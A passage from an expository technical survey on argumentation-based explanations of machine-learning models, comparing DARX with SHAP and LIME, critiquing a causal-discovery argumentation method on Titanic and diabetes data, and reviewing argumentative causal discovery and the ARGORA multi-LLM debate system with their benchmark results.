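The DARX has no arrow from devaluation. It shows that the negative news supports the predicted drop in confidence and the healthy housing market counts against it. It also shows that the drop supports the event and the share price trend counts against the event. This explains better than four scores how the classifier reached its prediction, but it doesn't show how large the effects are.

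The example also shows a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. If the housing market were unhealthy, the probability of the event would stay at 0.60 according to the paper's table, although a reader following the arrows would expect it to rise. The change would raise the probability of a drop in confidence from 0.60 to 1, but the second classifier receives only the prediction "drop", which is the same in both cases. So housing's score of −0.05 in the ordinary SHAP graph also fails the naive test, and anyone who reads the DARX's two accurate arrows as a chain would make the same mistake.

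Critical influences are more reliable here. If the news were not negative, the first classifier would no longer predict a drop in confidence, and the probability of the event would fall to 0. So the news is critical for the drop and the drop is critical for the event, while housing is critical for neither. Albini and colleagues proved in 2020 that critical influences have a guarantee that DARX lacks. If only one path of influences joins two variables and every step on it is critical, changing the first variable changes the last, provided that the other influences along the path stay the same.

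### How often SHAP and LIME fail the tests

Albini and colleagues then used seven datasets or ready-made networks to measure how often the arrows in SHAP and LIME explanations fail the tests. The seven include data on German borrowers, Californian housing, home-equity credit (HELOC) and LendingClub loans, and a network about diseases in babies (Child). The classifiers were naive Bayes, tree-augmented naive Bayes (a variant that allows some links between features), chains of Bayesian classifiers and chains of tree-based classifiers. The table gives the percentage of arrows that failed the dialectical test, averaged over 100 samples for each dataset.

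| Data | Classifier | SHAP | LIME | SHAP along the structure | LIME along the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | naive Bayes | 16.4 | 17.1 | – | – |
| German | naive Bayes | 54.6 | 49.6 | – | – |
| California | tree-augmented naive Bayes | 16.8 | 16.8 | – | – |
| Insurance | Bayesian chain | 78.8 | 93.1 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Child | Bayesian chain | 75.4 | 91.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| HELOC | tree-based chain | 94.4 | 97.9 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
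| LendingClub | tree-based chain | 94.5 | 98.6 | 52.3 | 57.6 |

The first three classifiers have no intermediate variables, so there is no separate structure to follow and no arrow can fail the structural test. On the two Bayesian chains, 67% and 71% of SHAP's arrows failed the test, as did about 89% and 90% of LIME's. On the tree-based chains, all the arrows from both methods failed.

The naive test is the easiest to defend, because an arrow that fails it points to a feature whose value makes no difference for this input. On the four chains, 60% to 73% of LIME's arrows failed. The paper's table shows SHAP passing except on HELOC, where 52% of its arrows failed, and LendingClub, where 16% did, though the paper's summary describes SHAP as passing. When the two methods followed the structure, no arrows failed the naive test except on HELOC, where 26% of SHAP's and 31% of LIME's still did.

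DARX would score zero on every test. To compute an explanation, the program changes each variable to each of its other values, so computing time grows only with the total number of values. Rago and colleagues calculated that the strict explanation for the Child network needs fewer than 60 predictions, while LIME with its default settings needs 5,000. In the 2023 experiments, a single prediction took between 3 microseconds and 436 milliseconds. At the slowest speed, 60 predictions would take about 26 seconds and 5,000 about 36 minutes.

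### What the failures mean

DARX has a rate of zero by design, because it keeps only the arrows that pass. Albini and colleagues present it mainly as proof that a method can meet all three conditions. They acknowledge that their tests cover only the features in an explanation, not those it leaves out. In Potyka and colleagues' terms, the tests measure correctness but not completeness.

The strict rule can leave many influences unlabelled. In the 2020 experiments, it labelled all influences in the voting records, where every feature has two values, but only 84% in the Shuttle data and 52% in the German credit data. In a dataset about emotions, with 72 features divided into nine bands each, it labelled 16%. A feature with nine bands gets an arrow only if its current band is the best or the worst of the nine. The explanation therefore depends on how the feature was divided, and finer bands tend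 to remove arrows even though they describe the person more precisely.

These omissions account for most of the dialectical failures on the simple classifiers. On Shuttle, SHAP agreed with the strict rule on 83.6% of influences, exactly the share that the strict rule labelled, so the two never gave a feature opposite signs. SHAP gave a sign to the remaining 16.4% and the strict rule gave none, which matches the failure rate in the 2023 paper. LIME's results on the German data are similar. The strict rule labelled 51.6% of influences, and LIME agreed with it on 50.1%.

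In these cases the methods disagree about the foil, the alternative to which the present value is compared. The strict rule compares the applicant's income band with every other band, while SHAP and LIME compare it with some kind of average. The looser version of influence-driven explanations also uses an average, and it agreed with LIME on 98.8% of influences for Shuttle and 83.6% for German, and with SHAP on 97.1% and 73.5%. For an applicant in the middle income band, "better than the average alternative" can be true and useful even though some alternatives are better, so we shouldn't count half of LIME's signs on the credit data as errors. But many readers will take a positive score to mean that any change would weaken the prediction, and most of the 40 people in the paper's experiment read a positive arrow much the same way.

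Devaluation's +0.03 also measures something different, namely its average effect over all the orders in which SHAP can reveal the features. In the toy classifier, devaluation affects the event only if the housing market is unhealthy and there is no negative news. With a positive share price trend, it then raises the probability of the event from 0 to 0.60. In a third of the orders, devaluation comes before both housing and news. An unhealthy housing market with no negative news is still possible at that point, so learning of the devaluation raises the average probability by just under 0.08. In all other orders it adds nothing, so the overall average is about 0.03.

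The score therefore correctly measures how much the devaluation contributes when we don't yet know the other features. This could interest an analyst who monitors the company under changing conditions. The score is misleading for someone who wants to know whether today's prediction depends on today's devaluation, because the news is in fact negative and the housing market healthy. For that purpose, the DARX correctly leaves devaluation out.

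The structural failures also depend partly on how one reads SHAP's scores. An arrow from news straight to the event is false if it means that the second classifier uses the news directly. But the scores only divide credit among the inputs, so the fair criticism is that they leave out the intermediate steps, which can be serious. In the Child network, 64% of the influences run from one predicted variable to another, and an explanation that uses only inputs cannot include them. For one baby with a predicted lung disease, the 2020 counterfactual explanation ran from grunting to abnormal lung tissue to the disease, and a doctor could check the middle step with an examination.

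The strongest evidence for following the network's structure comes from SHAP and LIME. On the Child network, applying them step by step reduced dialectical failures from 75.4% to 21.2% for SHAP and from 91.2% to 21.2% for LIME. Unlike DARX's perfect score, this improvement isn't guaranteed by design, because neither method was designed to pass the test. Part of it may come from the shorter distances, because a change is more likely to affect the next variable than one several steps away. A user who wants the sizes of influences as well as intermediate reasons could reasonably choose step-by-step SHAP or LIME over DARX, and use the naive test to remove scores such as devaluation's.

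These explanations require a classifier whose intermediate variables have names people understand. Neural networks lack this structure, so Albini and colleagues suggest extracting causal models from them. If the extracted model were wrong, an arrow could pass the structural test and still misdescribe the network.

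## From discovered causal graphs to arguments on the Titanic and diabetes data

Reinforcement explanations, as Rago and colleagues define them, require a causal model, but most datasets come without one. In *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) infer a causal graph from the data, a step called causal discovery, and then turn it into an argument graph. They took inspiration from Arg-XAI, a tool that Bistarelli and colleagues presented in 2022 for explaining machine-learning results with argumentation, and added causal discovery.

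They tried the method on two standard datasets. One records whether each of 891 Titanic passengers survived, along with their ticket class, sex, age, fare, port of embarkation, number of siblings or spouses on board, and number of parents or children on board. The other records eight medical measurements for each of 768 women and whether she was diagnosed with diabetes.

### Inferring the graph

The method first divides each numerical variable into ranges, using the cut points that give the most information about the outcome. One cut for age falls at 6.5 years, so "under 6.5" becomes a yes-or-no variable. Categories such as "male" and "third class" also become yes-or-no variables. An explanation can then mention small children instead of age in general.

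The graph comes from FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm that infers causal structure from patterns of statistical independence. FCI first links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or among cases with the same values of certain other variables. Suppose education affects health only through income. Education and health are then related overall but unrelated among people with the same income, so FCI removes the link between them.

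FCI finds the directions of arrows by looking for colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others, and it is informative when those two are not linked to each other. Suppose income and payment history are unrelated, and a bank refuses everyone with a low income or missed payments. Among the refused applicants, income and payment history are related, because anyone refused despite a good income must have missed payments. Only a collider produces this pattern, so both arrows must point to the refusal.

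Many other arrows remain ambiguous. For example, the chain from education through income to health implies the same independences as the reversed chain and as a graph in which income causes both education and health. Graphs that independence tests cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, and FCI can identify only the class. Unlike the simpler PC algorithm, FCI also allows for hidden common causes, which it marks with two-headed arrows.

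Salgado and colleagues run FCI twice, for a reason they explain in an earlier paper, *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026). Their independence test, Fisher's z-test, requires inverting the variables' covariance matrix. Every passenger travelled in exactly one class, so the three class variables add up to 1 and the matrix has no inverse. Leaving out one category solves the problem but loses information about that category. They therefore leave out the first category of each variable in one run and the last in the other. In both runs, they allow arrows into the outcome but not out of it, since survival cannot have influenced the ticket class.

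They then merge the two graphs by what they call majority voting. They keep an arrow if more runs found it than found its reverse, so with two runs, one vote is enough if the other run didn't find the reverse. An arrow from "male" can get at most one vote, because the other run contains "female" instead. Merging therefore gives little protection against errors in a single run.

### From correlations to attacks

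Each yes-or-no variable in the merged graph becomes an argument, and the outcome becomes two rival arguments, such as "survived" and "died". An arrow is a support if the correlation between its two variables is positive and an attack if it is negative. Its weight is the size of the correlation, and the method discards correlations weaker than 0.05. Ranges or categories of the same variable attack each other with weight 1, since a person's value can't be both under and over 6.5.

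The result is a bipolar argumentation framework. Salgado and colleagues convert it into a framework that has only attacks, using three composition rules:

1. If A supports B and B supports C, then A supports C. The new weight is the product of the two old ones.
2. If A supports B and B attacks C, then A attacks C. The new weight is again the product.
3. If A attacks B and C supports B, then C attacks A, with the weight of C's support.

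Suppose, with invented weights, third class supports "low fare" with weight 0.5, and "low fare" attacks "survived" with weight 0.2. By the second rule, third class attacks "survived" with weight 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This product is reasonable if the fare is the only connection between class and survival and the relationships are linear. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and B and C do too, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1, but the first rule always gives a support of 0.25.

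The third rule has stranger results. In the Titanic data, "male" attacks "survived" and "first class" supports "survived", so the rule makes "first class" attack "male". But these arguments are facts about passengers, and a man could travel first class. The rule makes more sense in a debate, where someone who defends a claim opposes its attackers.

The method includes each attack with a probability proportional to its weight. Each combination of attacks gives a possible attack graph. For example, two attacks with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 give four possible graphs. The graph with neither attack has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as does the one with only the stronger attack, and the other two have probability 0.1 each. Salgado and colleagues generate the top 50 graphs and compute the semi-stable extensions of each.

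A semi-stable extension is an admissible set with the largest possible range, where the range consists of the set's members and everything they attack. For example, suppose a and b attack each other, b also attacks c, and c and d each attack themselves. No stable extension exists, because only d attacks d, and d cannot belong to a conflict-free set. Both {a} and {b} are preferred extensions, but the range of {a} contains only a and b, while the range of {b} also contains c. So {b} is the only semi-stable extension. Salgado and colleagues chose this rule because every finite framework has a semi-stable extension and because it accepts or rejects as many features as possible.

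### The extensions for the two datasets

The Titanic graph had 17 arguments, 15 supports and 17 attacks. After the conversion, it had 18 arguments and 57 attacks. Salgado and colleagues present two extensions as representative.

| Feature | Extension with death | Extension with survival |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | male | female |
| Ticket class | third | first |
| Fare | below 7.133 | 10.481 to 74.375 |
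| Age | under 6.5 | under 6.5 |
| Port | Cherbourg | Cherbourg |
| Siblings or spouse on board | yes | yes |
| Parents or children on board | yes | yes |

In their reading, the passenger in the first extension died because he was male and travelled third class on a cheap ticket, while the passenger in the second survived because she was female and travelled first class at a moderate fare. This fits the "women and children first" evacuation policy, which they mention. But their reading leaves out the last four rows of the table, including the age under 6.5, which appears in both extensions. In the full extension, the passenger who died was a small boy. His age should have counted in his favour, and it cannot explain why he died rather than survived, since the survivor was also under 6.5.

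The method itself may explain this. Since a variable's value ranges attack each other, a set that includes one of them contains or attacks more arguments than a set that includes none. Semi-stable semantics therefore tends to choose a value for every feature, whether or not the feature matters. The top 50 graphs may also lack most of the weak attacks. If "top" means most probable and an attack's probability equals its weight, the most probable graph omits every attack with a weight below 0.5. In the graph behind the first extension, "under 6.5" cannot have attacked "died", because the extension contains both and an extension cannot contain conflicting arguments.

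The diabetes graph had 17 arguments, 13 supports and 13 attacks, and the conversion produced 18 arguments and 100 attacks. The extension with diabetes has glucose of at least 127.5, insulin of at least 121, a body mass index of at least 27.85, an age of at least 28.5, seven or more pregnancies, and high values for skin thickness and family history. The extension without diabetes has the lower range for each of these features. Salgado and colleagues write that every feature value in one extension has a conflicting counterpart in the other, but blood pressure is below 69 in both, and they leave it out of their interpretation of both.

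The extensions are easy to read, and they show which values tend to occur together, which a list of separate scores doesn't. However, they describe typical cases more than they explain individual ones. Salgado and colleagues call them local explanations but describe no step for entering a particular passenger's values. A man who died in first class fits neither Titanic extension. The extensions also leave out the arrows, so a reader must return to the graph to see that class affected survival partly through the fare.

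### An explanation of the data

None of the steps in the paper uses a model's prediction, although the title refers to explaining machine-learning models. The cut points, the independence tests and the correlations all use the recorded outcomes. For the Titanic, Salgado and colleagues trained a random forest with 84% accuracy and a decision tree with 82%, but only to compare the results. If we replaced the random forest with a program that predicted survival from the port alone, the extensions would stay the same. The method therefore explains the data and not a model, as FADO does.

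This is a problem for the paper's motivating example, a skin-cancer model that may rely on text in the medical images instead of the skin. The method would give the same explanation whether or not the model had this fault. A possible remedy is to replace the recorded outcomes with the model's predictions before the first step. The independence tests could then help identify features that the model ignores, although the signs would still come from correlations.

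Salgado and colleagues support their results by comparing them with SHAP and the decision trees. SHAP ranked sex, class and age highest for the Titanic data, and glucose, body mass index, pregnancies and age highest for the diabetes data. They write that the extensions retain these features most consistently. But both Titanic extensions contain all seven features, and both diabetes extensions contain all eight, so retention cannot show that some features matter more than others.

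The trees split at about the same values as the method, an age of 6.5 years in the Titanic data and a glucose level of 127.5 in the diabetes data. This is also weak evidence, because the trees' splits and the method's cut points are computed in much the same way and from the same data.

Even perfect agreement with SHAP could not show that the method is better than SHAP. If the two methods disagreed, deciding which was right about the model would require an independent test of fidelity. Salgado and colleagues leave fidelity measures to future work, along with tests of whether the explanations change correctly when features change. They also report no experiment with users, so the claim that the explanations are easier for people to understand is untested.

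### Correlations with the wrong sign

Salgado and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the causal graph. Hidden common causes are likely in both datasets. For example, aspects of social position that the Titanic data omit could affect both ticket class and survival, and diet and exercise could affect body mass index, glucose and diabetes. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each dataset, the independence tests can easily miss real links or find false ones. The output is an equivalence class of graphs, and nobody has compared the inferred graphs with a known true graph. Salgado and colleagues therefore call their explanations plausible hypotheses, not confirmed causal accounts.

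Another problem would remain even if every arrow were right. The method takes the sign of each arrow from a simple correlation, which can differ from the sign of the causal effect. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, with these results:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
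| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

If severity is the only common cause, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in both severity groups. But the correlation between drug and recovery is about −0.15, because the patients who received the drug were already sicker. A correct causal graph would have an arrow from the drug to recovery, and the method would label it an attack. Comparing patients of equal severity would avoid this mistake, and the graph shows the need for that comparison through its arrows from severity to both drug and recovery. However, the method uses the graph only to decide where the arrows go, not to estimate the effects they represent.

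A variable that acts through two routes causes a similar problem. If a higher income raises both savings and debt, the correlation between income and the bank's decision mixes the effects of the two routes, so it cannot give the right sign for a direct arrow from income to the decision.

### Settling contradictions between independence tests

The Titanic method uses argumentation only after the graph is finished, but argumentation can also help to build the graph. Independence tests on limited data often contradict each other, and formal argumentation offers ways to decide which conflicting claims to accept.

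*Improving the Reliability of Causal Discovery from Small Data Sets Using Argumentation* (Bromberg and Margaritis, 2009) applied this idea to test results linked by Judea Pearl's axioms of independence. The axioms are incomplete, so contradictions can go undetected. *Argumentative Causal Discovery* (Russo, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) instead checks the results against the causal graphs themselves, using assumption-based argumentation. In this kind of argumentation, an argument derives a claim from assumptions by rules, and a set of assumptions attacks any assumption whose contrary follows from the set.

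For each pair of variables, the three rival assumptions are an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, and no arrow. Other assumptions are that two variables are independent, either outright or given some others. The rules exclude cycles and imply that two variables are dependent whenever the arrows form an open path between them. A path is open if we hold none of its variables fixed except colliders and, for every collider on it, we hold fixed either the collider or one of its effects.

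Russo and colleagues proved that each stable extension corresponds to exactly one causal graph without cycles, together with the independences that this graph implies. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs. Two of these are cycles, so there are 25 stable extensions. Adding a test result as a fact removes every extension whose graph is inconsistent with it. If the test results contradict each other, no extension remains.

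The example has four variables: rain, watering the plants on a roof terrace, a wet terrace and a wet street. In the true graph, rain and watering both wet the terrace, and rain and a wet terrace both wet the street. Rain and watering are independent, but they become dependent once we know the terrace is wet, because if it hasn't rained, somebody must have watered the plants. In the data, however, they wrongly appeared to remain independent.

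Majority-PC, an improved version of the PC algorithm, ran 23 independence tests. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as far from independence as the observed data if the variables are independent. A p-value below a threshold α, here 0.05, counts as a dependence. The table shows six of the results.

| Reported result | p-value | Correct? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
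| rain and watering independent | 0.45 | yes | 0.71 |
| rain and watering independent, given the street | 0.52 | no | 0.37 |
| rain and watering independent, given the terrace | 0.33 | no | 0.32 |
| watering and street independent, given rain | 0.05 | no | 0.25 |
| rain and watering independent, given terrace and street | 0.39 | no | 0.00 |
| watering and street dependent, given rain and terrace | 0.03 | no | 0.00 |

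No graph fits all the results. Other tests found that rain and watering are each related to the street, so some path must connect rain and watering. Any path is open when certain variables are held fixed, yet the tests found rain and watering independent no matter which variables were held fixed. Majority-PC returned a wrong graph from these results.

Russo and colleagues rank the results by strength and remove the weakest ones until at least one graph fits the rest. With $d$ variables in total and $s$ of them held fixed, the strength is

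$$S = \left(1 - \frac{s}{d-2}\right)\gamma(p), \qquad \gamma(p) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{p}{2\alpha} & \text{if } p < \alpha,\\[2mm] \dfrac{p + 1 - 2\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

γ is lowest, at 0.5, when the p-value equals the threshold. The factor in front lowers the strength of tests that hold many variables fixed, because these tests are less accurate. For rain and watering with nothing held fixed, the strength is (0.45 + 1 − 0.1)/1.9 = 0.71. After removing the nine weakest results, including the five wrong ones in the table, the method finds exactly one graph, the true one.

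The ranking is only a rule of thumb. When two variables are independent, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 0.9 is not stronger evidence of independence than 0.4. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that using p-values as strengths is neither sound nor consistent.

### Benchmark results

Russo and colleagues tested the method on four networks with known graphs (Cancer, Earthquake, Survey and Asia), which have five to eight variables. They counted the causal effects someone would get wrong by relying on the inferred graph. The result is an equivalence class of graphs, so they did this for both the best and the worst graph in the class. The method's advantage was mainly in the worst case, where it made significantly fewer errors than Majority-PC on all four networks, although both used the same tests. In the best case, it beat all its competitors only on Earthquake and Asia.

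Wei, Chen and Liao (2026), in *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation*, report much less favourable figures for the 2024 method. They scored each method on finding the right links, regardless of direction, with 1 as a perfect score. The 2024 method scored 0.50 on Asia and 0.42 on Survey, while Majority-PC scored 0.93 and 0.62. This comparison may be unfair because the two methods may have been run with different statistical tests. They ran Majority-PC with a chi-squared test, which suits the categorical data in these networks better than Fisher's z-test. But their figures for the 2024 method's causal errors match those from the 2024 experiments, which used Fisher's z-test.

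Majority-PC's own results suggest how much the choice of test can matter. On Asia, its worst-case errors per true arrow were about 5.1 in the 2024 experiments and 1.4 in those of Wei and colleagues. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason for concern about the Titanic and diabetes graphs, which also come from Fisher's z-test on categorical data. Salgado and colleagues mention that other tests could replace it but report no results with them.

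Wei and colleagues' own method gives each possible link a strength and gradually weakens it based on independence test results. For each pair of variables, it uses the result with the largest p-value. If that p-value is 0.62, for example, the independence claim has a strength of (0.62 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.6, and each round multiplies the link's strength by 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Part of the weakening also applies to neighbouring links that would connect the two variables by another route. After up to 20 rounds, the method removes links with a strength below 0.05.

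This approach did better than Majority-PC on Survey, scoring 0.76, and slightly worse on Asia, scoring 0.92. It also scales to networks with dozens of variables, while Wei and colleagues could run the 2024 method only on the small networks. But the final graph need not agree with any particular set of test results, so a user can't trace it back to them as exactly.

### Choosing which results to give up

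Removing the weakest results first can discard results that have nothing to do with the contradiction. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the set of results with the smallest total strength whose removal makes the rest consistent.

The example concerns education, race, occupation and income, with 14 test results, five of them wrong. The 2024 method removes the five weakest results, whose strengths total 2.59, but two of them are correct. Only one of the three arrows in its graph is right. The new method removes three results, all wrong, whose strengths total 2.04. One of them had the maximum strength of 1, so the 2024 method would have removed it last. The new graph has three arrows, all correct, but it lacks the true arrow from education to income because two wrong results remain.

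Users can check why the new method removes each result. For example, it removes the claim that education and occupation are independent given income, but keeps the claim that education and income are independent given occupation. Together, the two claims would imply that education and occupation are unconditionally independent, which contradicts another result the method keeps.

A user who disagrees can make the program keep the removed claim. The program then finds the consistent set with the lowest total that includes it. That total is 2.07 instead of 2.04, so the original choice was close. In this example the user's claim is false, but the program cannot detect this. Russo and colleagues guarantee only that the graph will be consistent with the user's correction.

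The two methods were compared on eight benchmarks, using a test for categorical data. The new method kept more correct test results and produced more accurate graphs on seven of them, and the two did equally well on Earthquake. Majority-PC and a score-based method, Fast Greedy Search, were still often more accurate, especially on randomly generated networks. But Majority-PC's graph agreed with all of its own test results in only 20% of runs. Argumentation therefore has a stronger case for traceability than for accuracy. A user can see which test results a graph depends on and dispute them, which is useful if the graph will later be the basis of an explanation.

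### Suggestions from language models

Causal knowledge can also come from outside the data. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, gave a language model the names and descriptions of the variables and asked it five times which arrows should or should not exist. They used only the suggestions that appeared in every answer. A suggestion could settle the direction of a link that the tests had found but could not add a new link.

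To reduce the risk that the model had memorised the answers, they built 54 new graphs from individual cause-and-effect relations found on the web. On graphs with five variables, the suggestions raised the accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. On graphs with fifteen, the score rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. Adding the same suggestions directly to Majority-PC gave 0.67 on these larger graphs.

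These gains may be larger than in practice, because another language model wrote the descriptions with access to the true graph. When the suggestions were poor but the test results were good, using the suggestions lowered accuracy by 0.12 on average. The program treats a suggested direction as a fact and discards test results that conflict with it, although Li and Russo would prefer to weigh the two against each other.

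### Explanations from an uncertain graph

On the Asia network, which has only eight variables, the results that the 2024 method kept were compatible with more than 10,000 equivalence classes on average. The 2026 method reduced this number by over 99%. If an explanation uses one of many compatible graphs, its arrows may reflect the choice of graph more than the data. A more cautious explanation would include only the arrows that all compatible graphs share, or list the test results each arrow depends on.

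Salgado and colleagues' extensions contain no such information. If FCI had found that fare influences ticket class, rather than the reverse, an extension could still list the same features, but it would be wrong to say that third class led to death through a low fare. A list of features can therefore make an explanation look more certain than the graph behind it.

Assumption-based argumentation could make the graph in Salgado and colleagues' method easier to check, but it assumes that there are no hidden common causes. They chose FCI because it allows for such causes. Computing time is another limit. Li and Russo kept the calculation manageable for networks of fewer than 30 variables by permanently excluding links that the first round of tests had removed. This rules out some graphs, and the guarantee that connects the graphs to the test results no longer fully applies.

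## Causal questions about a debate between language models

An argument graph extracted from a classifier or a dataset may not match its source. This risk disappears if a program computes the decision from the graph itself. Suppose a bank's program collects arguments for and against a loan, gives each one a starting strength, and approves the loan if a fixed formula gives the claim "the applicant will repay" a strength above 0.5. Explaining the graph then explains the decision, because nothing else affects the result.

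In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) prompt a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write one argument for a claim and one against it, and to rate how convincing each one is. A formula then turns the ratings into a verdict of true or false.

### Calculating a verdict with DF-QuAD

The graph is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which is a bipolar framework whose arguments all have starting strengths, here between 0 and 1. The formula is a gradual semantics called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines the strengths $s_j$ of a claim's supporters and the strengths $a_i$ of its attackers:

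$$S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - s_j), \qquad A = 1 - \prod_i (1 - a_i).$$

If the claim has starting strength $v$, its final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v + (1 - v)(S - A) & \text{if } S \ge A,\\ v - v\,(A - S) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its starting strength, so the calculation begins at the outermost arguments and works inwards to the claim.

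If a claim has a starting strength of 0.5, one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.4, the surplus of support is 0.2, so the claim moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.6. Without the attacker, it would have ended at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the attack lowered its final strength by 0.2. Without the supporter, it would have ended at 0.3, so the support raised its final strength by 0.3.

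### How ARGORA builds its graph and cuts it

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to a discussion between several language models. The system uses DF-QuAD by default and offers four other rules.

One language model, the orchestrator, assigns specialist roles to several others, the experts. Each expert answers the question without seeing the other answers, and each distinct answer becomes the root of its own tree of arguments. The experts then give reasons for or against every answer, review each other's reasons, and reply when their own are attacked. The program drops arguments that largely repeat others. The orchestrator rates the remaining arguments on relevance, evidence and logic, and each argument's starting strength is the mean of its three ratings. The debate's output is the answer with the highest final strength.

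Jin and colleagues treat each tree as a structural causal model. Every argument is a variable, its starting strength is an exogenous input, and the DF-QuAD formula is its equation. An intervention cuts one arrow by removing one input from one equation and leaves the starting strengths and other equations unchanged. In the calculation above, cutting the attacker's arrow gives the 0.8.

The program can also search for a single cut that would change the winner. The paper illustrates this with four invented answers.

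| Answer | Starting strength | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Answer 2 starts 0.17 behind answer 3 but wins by 0.02, because the arguments raise it by 0.16 and lower answer 3 by 0.03. The margin is so small that removing one strong argument for answer 2 could reverse the result. If no single removal changes the winner, the decision doesn't depend on any one argument.

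Cutting one argument at a time is less informative when arguments overlap. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and two supporters at 0.9 raise it to 0.995. Cutting either supporter lowers it only to 0.95, while cutting both lowers it to 0.5. Each supporter therefore seems to matter very little, although together they account for the whole rise. This is a milder form of the overdetermination that leaves a reinforcement explanation empty. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of single cuts aren't additive, and they remove near-duplicates partly because these make the effects too small to be useful.

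ARGORA's override step also weakens the claim that the graph makes the decision. The orchestrator separately judges the answers without seeing the graph's strengths. If it prefers a different answer and is confident enough, the program looks for a single cut that makes this answer win, and may adopt the result. The cut then doesn't explain the decision, because the program chose it to fit a judgement made without the graph's strengths. This rarely matters in practice. Across the 2,454 questions in the main experiments, overrides corrected three answers and made one correct answer wrong.

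### ARGORA's results

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with three experts. The tests were MMLU-Pro (questions from many fields), MedQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and three kinds of MuSR puzzle (reasoning about long stories). The table compares ARGORA, before any overrides, with a single direct answer and with a majority vote of three answers to a prompt like ARGORA's. The last two columns compare the answer that has the highest starting strength with the one that has the highest final strength, to isolate the effect of the arguments.

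| Test | Single answer | Vote of three | ARGORA | Errors corrected by the graph | Errors introduced by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.8% | 20 | 11 |
| MedQA | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 14 | 5 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.2% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 8 | 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.4% | 45.9% | 45.0% | 12 | 10 |
| Murder mysteries | 61.2% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 14 | 7 |
| Object placement | 52.3% | 51.1% | 52.3% | 7 | 11 |
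| Team allocation | 53.6% | 53.2% | 56.4% | 9 | 8 |

Across the seven tests, the graph corrected 84 wrong answers and made 56 correct ones wrong. The difference was statistically significant only on MedQA, where a vote of three direct answers scored 82.2%, still higher than ARGORA.

The largest gain, on TruthfulQA, came mostly from steps before ARGORA weighs the arguments. Choosing the answer with the highest starting strength would have given 87.4%. On MMLU-Pro and the murder mysteries, the same method would have given 62.0% and 63.6%, about the same as the vote, so weighing the arguments accounts for the improvement on those two. The comparison with voting also favours ARGORA somewhat, because its experts write reviews and replies as well as answers, which takes far more computation than three votes.

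Jin and colleagues repeated five of the tests with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, and five experts. ARGORA beat the best vote on three tests and lost on two. On team allocation, the graph corrected 17 wrong answers and made 3 correct answers wrong, but the best vote still scored higher, at 79.6% against 78.0%. On GPQA Diamond, the graph corrected 9 wrong answers and made 14 correct answers wrong.

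They also describe a fabricated report of a ransomware attack that contained four planted inconsistencies. Three experts based on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, found all four, while a single copy of the same model found none and judged the report real. Two much larger models also judged it real. This illustrates well what a discussion can bring out, but it is only one case.

### How much the arguments contribute to a verdict

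Freedman and colleagues tested their simpler system on three sets of 500 claims, adapted from TruthfulQA, StrategyQA (questions that require several steps of reasoning) and MedQA. Half of the claims in each set were true. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini. For "Confidence only", the model generates a confidence estimate for the claim, and anything above 50% counts as "true". In the last two columns, the system uses one argument for the claim and one against it.

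| Claims from | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Confidence only | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, claim starts at the model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyQA | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| MedQA | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning and can also explain its verdicts. That is true of the last column, but its figures are also almost identical to those for "confidence only". When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and only the arguments count, accuracy falls by 7 to 9 percentage points. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's rating of the claim itself, which the graph does not explain. The arguments helped some other models more. Mixtral, an open model, scored 77% on the TruthfulQA claims with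 confidence only and 81% when the arguments were added.

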